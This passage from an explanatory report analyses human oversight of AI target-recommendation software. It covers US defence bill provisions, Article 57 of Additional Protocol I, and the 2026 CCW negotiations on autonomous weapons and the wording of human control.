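| The system provides adequate monitoring data | Help the analyst notice that a detector has become less accurate |
| The system records the data and logic behind target selection | Show that the warehouse's classification rests on one old entry |
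| The Pentagon keeps a repository of failures and near misses | Let others learn from a wrong suggestion that the analyst caught |
| The Pentagon's testing office checks systems in realistic conditions | Provide an error rate to compare with the score on the screen |

The records would probably be the most useful, but they might reach the analyst too late, since a system could store them for investigators without displaying them. The tests would need staff, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two thirds. None of the requirements Liang describes sets a minimum review time or calls for an independent source. It is unclear whether the draft's definitions would cover a platform like Maven or only the weapons it sends orders to.

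The draft's rule on nuclear weapons has a similar gap. It would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but would not stop software from recommending where to aim one. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to ban such recommendations in a separate bill.

The Democratic senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly also made separate proposals, including Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act. Liang finds their proposals more specific than the committee's draft about protecting Americans from surveillance, the other issue in the Anthropic dispute. Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton got a section into the draft that would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential military skills. The assessment could matter for how well people check AI suggestions, because an analyst who has spent a year approving them may have become worse at finding targets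 without them.

The House version would leave more to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it gives fewer details. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). As of 4 December negotiators had not released the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), so it is unclear whether it includes the language on human judgment.

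If negotiators drop the language, it may well return. Much of it comes from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee when Democrats take control in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### The hearing of 16 September

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026) links this concern to speed in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The warning applies directly to Anthropic's limit on weapons, which depends on whether a person decides, and to any contract or policy that treats a person's click as sufficient control. It applies less to the Senate draft, which would at least require the Pentagon to ensure that people exercise judgement.

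Congress or the Pentagon could meet the witnesses' concern with a rule that an inspector can check. For planned strikes, the rule might require a recent image of the site and one source other than the target database, with the dates of both on record. It might also require a second person to settle any conflict between the image and the other source. At 20 minutes per target, 42 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift, which is feasible before a planned campaign.

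Troops under fire who need help within five minutes would need an exception, because the same rule would be too slow for them. A commander in a hurry might be tempted to use the exception for planned targets too, so the rule would have to limit it to targets that emerge during an operation. The software could enforce this limit by refusing to send a planned target to a weapon until both dates are in the record.

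## International law and negotiations

The law of armed conflict already applies to an analyst who gets a target from software. The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that they are not attacking civilians or civilian objects. The United States and Israel never joined the Protocol, but the ICRC and many governments treat the duty as customary law, which also applies to states that have not joined the treaty. The drafters did not have targeting software in mind, and the treaty gives no specific guidance on targets identified by a program.

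### What counts as feasible

States commonly take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. For a planned strike, feasible steps can include getting a new photograph, searching a public map and asking a second analyst.

Software complicates this by increasing the number of targets a staff can consider. Suppose 20 analysts have eight hours to check 200 suggested targets, or 48 minutes for each. If faster software suggests 1,000 and the commander wants them all approved by evening, the analysts have less than ten minutes for each. Half-hour checks are then impossible, but only because the commander wants so many targets approved that day. The commander could instead have 320 checked for half an hour each and leave the rest for later. Article 57 doesn't address this situation directly, but a pace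 the commander chose freely seems a poor excuse for skipping a check, and a much weaker one than having troops who will be overrun by evening.

Faster software can also make more checking feasible by freeing time that analysts used to spend copying data. An army with good software therefore arguably has to check more than one without it.

According to an article in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, the Israeli military uses AI only to gather intelligence, at an early stage of developing a target. Later stages include corroboration, and legal advisers review both the facts and the lawfulness of the attack. On this view, AI output is one more kind of intelligence, and the usual review is enough.

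The ICRC advises checking the output of AI decision support systems against all other reasonably available intelligence. Dorsey and Bo argue that these systems deserve closer legal scrutiny throughout the targeting cycle, because commanders use them when deciding on precautions and proportionality.

The Israeli view is right that the law mainly regulates the attack, not each step in gathering intelligence. A wrong suggestion does no harm if a lawyer finds a photograph that contradicts it. But a lawyer who sees only the file can approve sound reasoning based on false facts. Former officials said that in Gaza, reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. The later review satisfies Article 57 only if the reviewers have their own evidence and time to examine it.

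Under the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and a similar presumption applies to schools and homes. No treaty defines "doubt" as a percentage, so a confidence score does not settle whether an attacker is sure enough. Even if a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten such identifications are correct, lawyers can disagree about whether the remaining 10% chance of error is doubt in the legal sense. They should agree more easily that an officer who can reduce that chance with a telephone call must make the call before attacking.

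### Relying on output that nobody can explain

Under the law, commanders need a good reason to believe a source in each case, such as a known error rate in similar conditions or separate evidence that agrees. The law does not require them to understand how the source works, and officers have long acted on reports from informants whose names they never learn.

Explanations matter more for a score like Lavender's than for a tank identified in a picture. An officer can check the tank by looking, but no picture can confirm that someone belongs to an armed group. Article 57 requires attackers to call off a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but an officer who doesn't know the reasons behind a score can't tell when it has gone out of date.

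States discussed a related problem in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised a draft paragraph that would have required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in humanitarian law. On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the paragraph. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", so the new text would ensure only that people *can* understand.

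His weaker requirement is realistic, since no government can guarantee that every operator understands a weapon. But an army could meet it by issuing a manual, even if no operator reads it. An operator can also understand what a weapon is likely to do without knowing why it selected one truck over another.

Under current law, a commander can probably use an AI system's unexplained output as part of the evidence for a strike. Relying on it alone is much harder to justify if another check was feasible.

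### Whether an army must use a better tool

If software identifies targets more reliably than people do, then "everything feasible" might include using it. A 2000 review of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, written by a committee for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal, offers some support for this. It concluded that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets, though they should have some discretion over which means to use and how.

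The word "available" limits this a lot. Article 57 is hard to read as requiring a poor country to buy a system like Maven, but it may well require a staff that already has a program for comparing targets with public maps to run it before a planned attack. If the program flags 60 of 1,000 targets and each flag takes 15 minutes to resolve, the extra work is 15 hours, or 45 minutes each for 20 analysts.

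It is harder to show that a tool is better. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, contrasts the claim that AI improves legal compliance with reports from Gaza, where AI may have encouraged people to rely on unverified output. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, opposes any reliance on such systems in targeting because she thinks their failings are permanent and could worsen civilian suffering.

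Her objection is stronger for some tools than for others. A false alarm from a program that looks for schools on a target list wastes 15 minutes of an analyst's time, while a mistake by a program that proposes new targets endangers somebody who was not on the list before. A legal duty to use AI is therefore easiest to defend for software that gives people reasons not to attack. Treating the absence of an alarm as proof that a building is military would still be risky, and some staff may have done this before the strike on Minab.

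### Which talks cover decision support

States are discussing military AI in several forums, but the talks that might lead to a treaty mostly leave out decision support.

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) records the mandate of the expert group, which concerns "lethal autonomous weapon systems", a category that does not include programs that recommend targets to an analyst.

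In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in the military domain. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, especially on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. The ICRC's advice on decision support comes from the submission it made in response in 2025.

The REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) also deal with military AI in general, including decision support. The Netherlands hosted the first in February 2023, and both the United States and China endorsed its call to action. About 60 states endorsed the document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the document, and the United States and China did not.

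The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. The declaration explicitly covers decision-support systems. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Under one provision, states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

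That provision comes closest to addressing the analyst's problem, but it is voluntary and relies on training. Training may have helped the West Point cadets resist wrong advice, but a trained analyst would still have only two minutes and one source.

| Process | Covers software that only recommends targets? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks under the CCW | No | Undecided; could lead to a binding protocol |
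| UN resolutions on AI in the military domain | Yes | Not binding |
| REAIM summits | Yes | Not binding |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Yes, explicitly | Not binding |

### What the experts agreed in September

The Geneva expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of meetings over three years. The report contains "elements" that a future agreement could use, but leaves open whether that agreement would be binding.

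The group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do. In a United Nations transcript from the final day, in den Bosch explains that what the system was designed for and its primary function do not matter. He adds that if an officer picks out a particular formation and the system attacks it, people have determined the targets. If the officer names only a category, such as any tank in a certain valley, the system determines which objects to attack and falls within the description.

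The capability test could cover some equipment that people use for decision support. The Patriot air-defence system would seem to count even in manual mode, because it can also fire by itself. Maven is less clear, because Palantir says its customers can choose how much of the targeting process to automate. If one version could select and strike targets without approval, states would have to decide whether it counts while an analyst still approves each target.

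The report is weaker than many states wanted. In den Bosch removed a paragraph on making and transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how people should exercise judgement and control. The ICRC had asked states in August to keep that level of detail.

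The ICRC also wanted two rules that the draft lacked: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a restriction of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. A weapon programmed to attack the bus may hit civilians after it returns to ordinary service. Decision-support software can make the same mistake if it relies on an old database entry, but a person at least has a chance to check when soldiers were last seen on the bus.

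### The words for human control

Much of the argument in Geneva has been over how to describe what people must do. Suppose an officer sends an armed drone over a valley for three hours to attack any tank it finds. The officer knows no civilians were in the valley that morning. After two hours, a family drives in and stops next to a tank.

Campaigners favour the phrase "meaningful human control". Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. On a strict reading, someone must have current information about the target area and be able to stop the weapon. But "meaningful" has no agreed definition, and an army could argue that limiting where and for how long a weapon operates is meaningful enough control.

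US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If an officer launches a weapon into a valley and a family arrives when nobody can intervene, the officer's judgement before the launch might still meet that standard. It would be hard to call that judgement appropriate, though, if the officer had not tried to find out whether civilians used the valley.

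The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise. The phrase adds control to judgement but lets the amount vary with the circumstances. Limits on time and area might be enough in an empty desert, while a valley with a road through it might require someone to watch a live feed. The chair asked delegations whether someone always needs to watch. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records him asking if people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects its target.

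By September 2026, delegations were calling the agreed concept "control and human judgment". Italy said that people could exercise it "directly or indirectly", which seems to answer yes to the chair's question. Because "human" now comes after "control", a state could argue that an automatic limit built into the drone counts as control. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation had defended the words "human control" partly because they help determine who is legally responsible when the use of a weapon breaks the law. France nevertheless reads the report as confirming that humans exercise control over these weapons.

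Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control. If other states share that reading, the officer with the drone has the same duties as before.

The Geneva text covers weapons, not decision support, so none of these phrases would apply to the analyst who has two minutes and a database entry to assess a target. If states adopted them for decision support, "meaningful" would probably help the analyst most. It would be hard to call an approval meaningful if the analyst had no way of discovering that the target was a school. An army could more easily argue that the same approval showed an "appropriate" level of judgement given the workload.

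### The November conference

The members of the Convention met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 members of the Convention. Those 66 are just over half of the Convention's 128 members, but it works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

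Russia led the resistance. In September it told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce harm. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose the form. In November, diplomats accused it of filibustering, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which includes no Russian reply.

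The United States also opposed committing to a binding treaty, but the same diplomats said it was looking for wording everyone could accept. In September it had praised the agreed language on control and human judgment and asked for several more years of expert work. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, also lists Israel among the opponents.

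China was more open. It told the September meeting that it supported developing rules within the Convention, and the Guardian counted it among the states willing to have a new protocol. But Russia was going to block the proposal anyway, so China risked little by taking this position, which is therefore weak evidence of what it would accept in a real negotiation.

The positions of some European states are less clear. The Guardian names Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, but France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. It also said it would work towards whatever mandate could win consensus, which may explain the difference.

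The conference ended early on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. The expert group will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year" (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

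Supporters of a treaty could pursue one in the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in its First Committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Assembly could adopt a treaty despite Russian and American objections, but the treaty would not bind either country unless that country joined. South Africa and South Korea both warned in September against splitting the work between forums.

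Moving the talks would bring in decision support only if states also widened the subject. That could make agreement harder, because far more armies use software that recommends targets than use weapons that choose their own targets. States could start with a smaller step, such as a shared rule that a target file must show which findings came from software and how old the data are. They could adopt this rule without agreeing on what "meaningful" human control is, and inspectors could check compliance.
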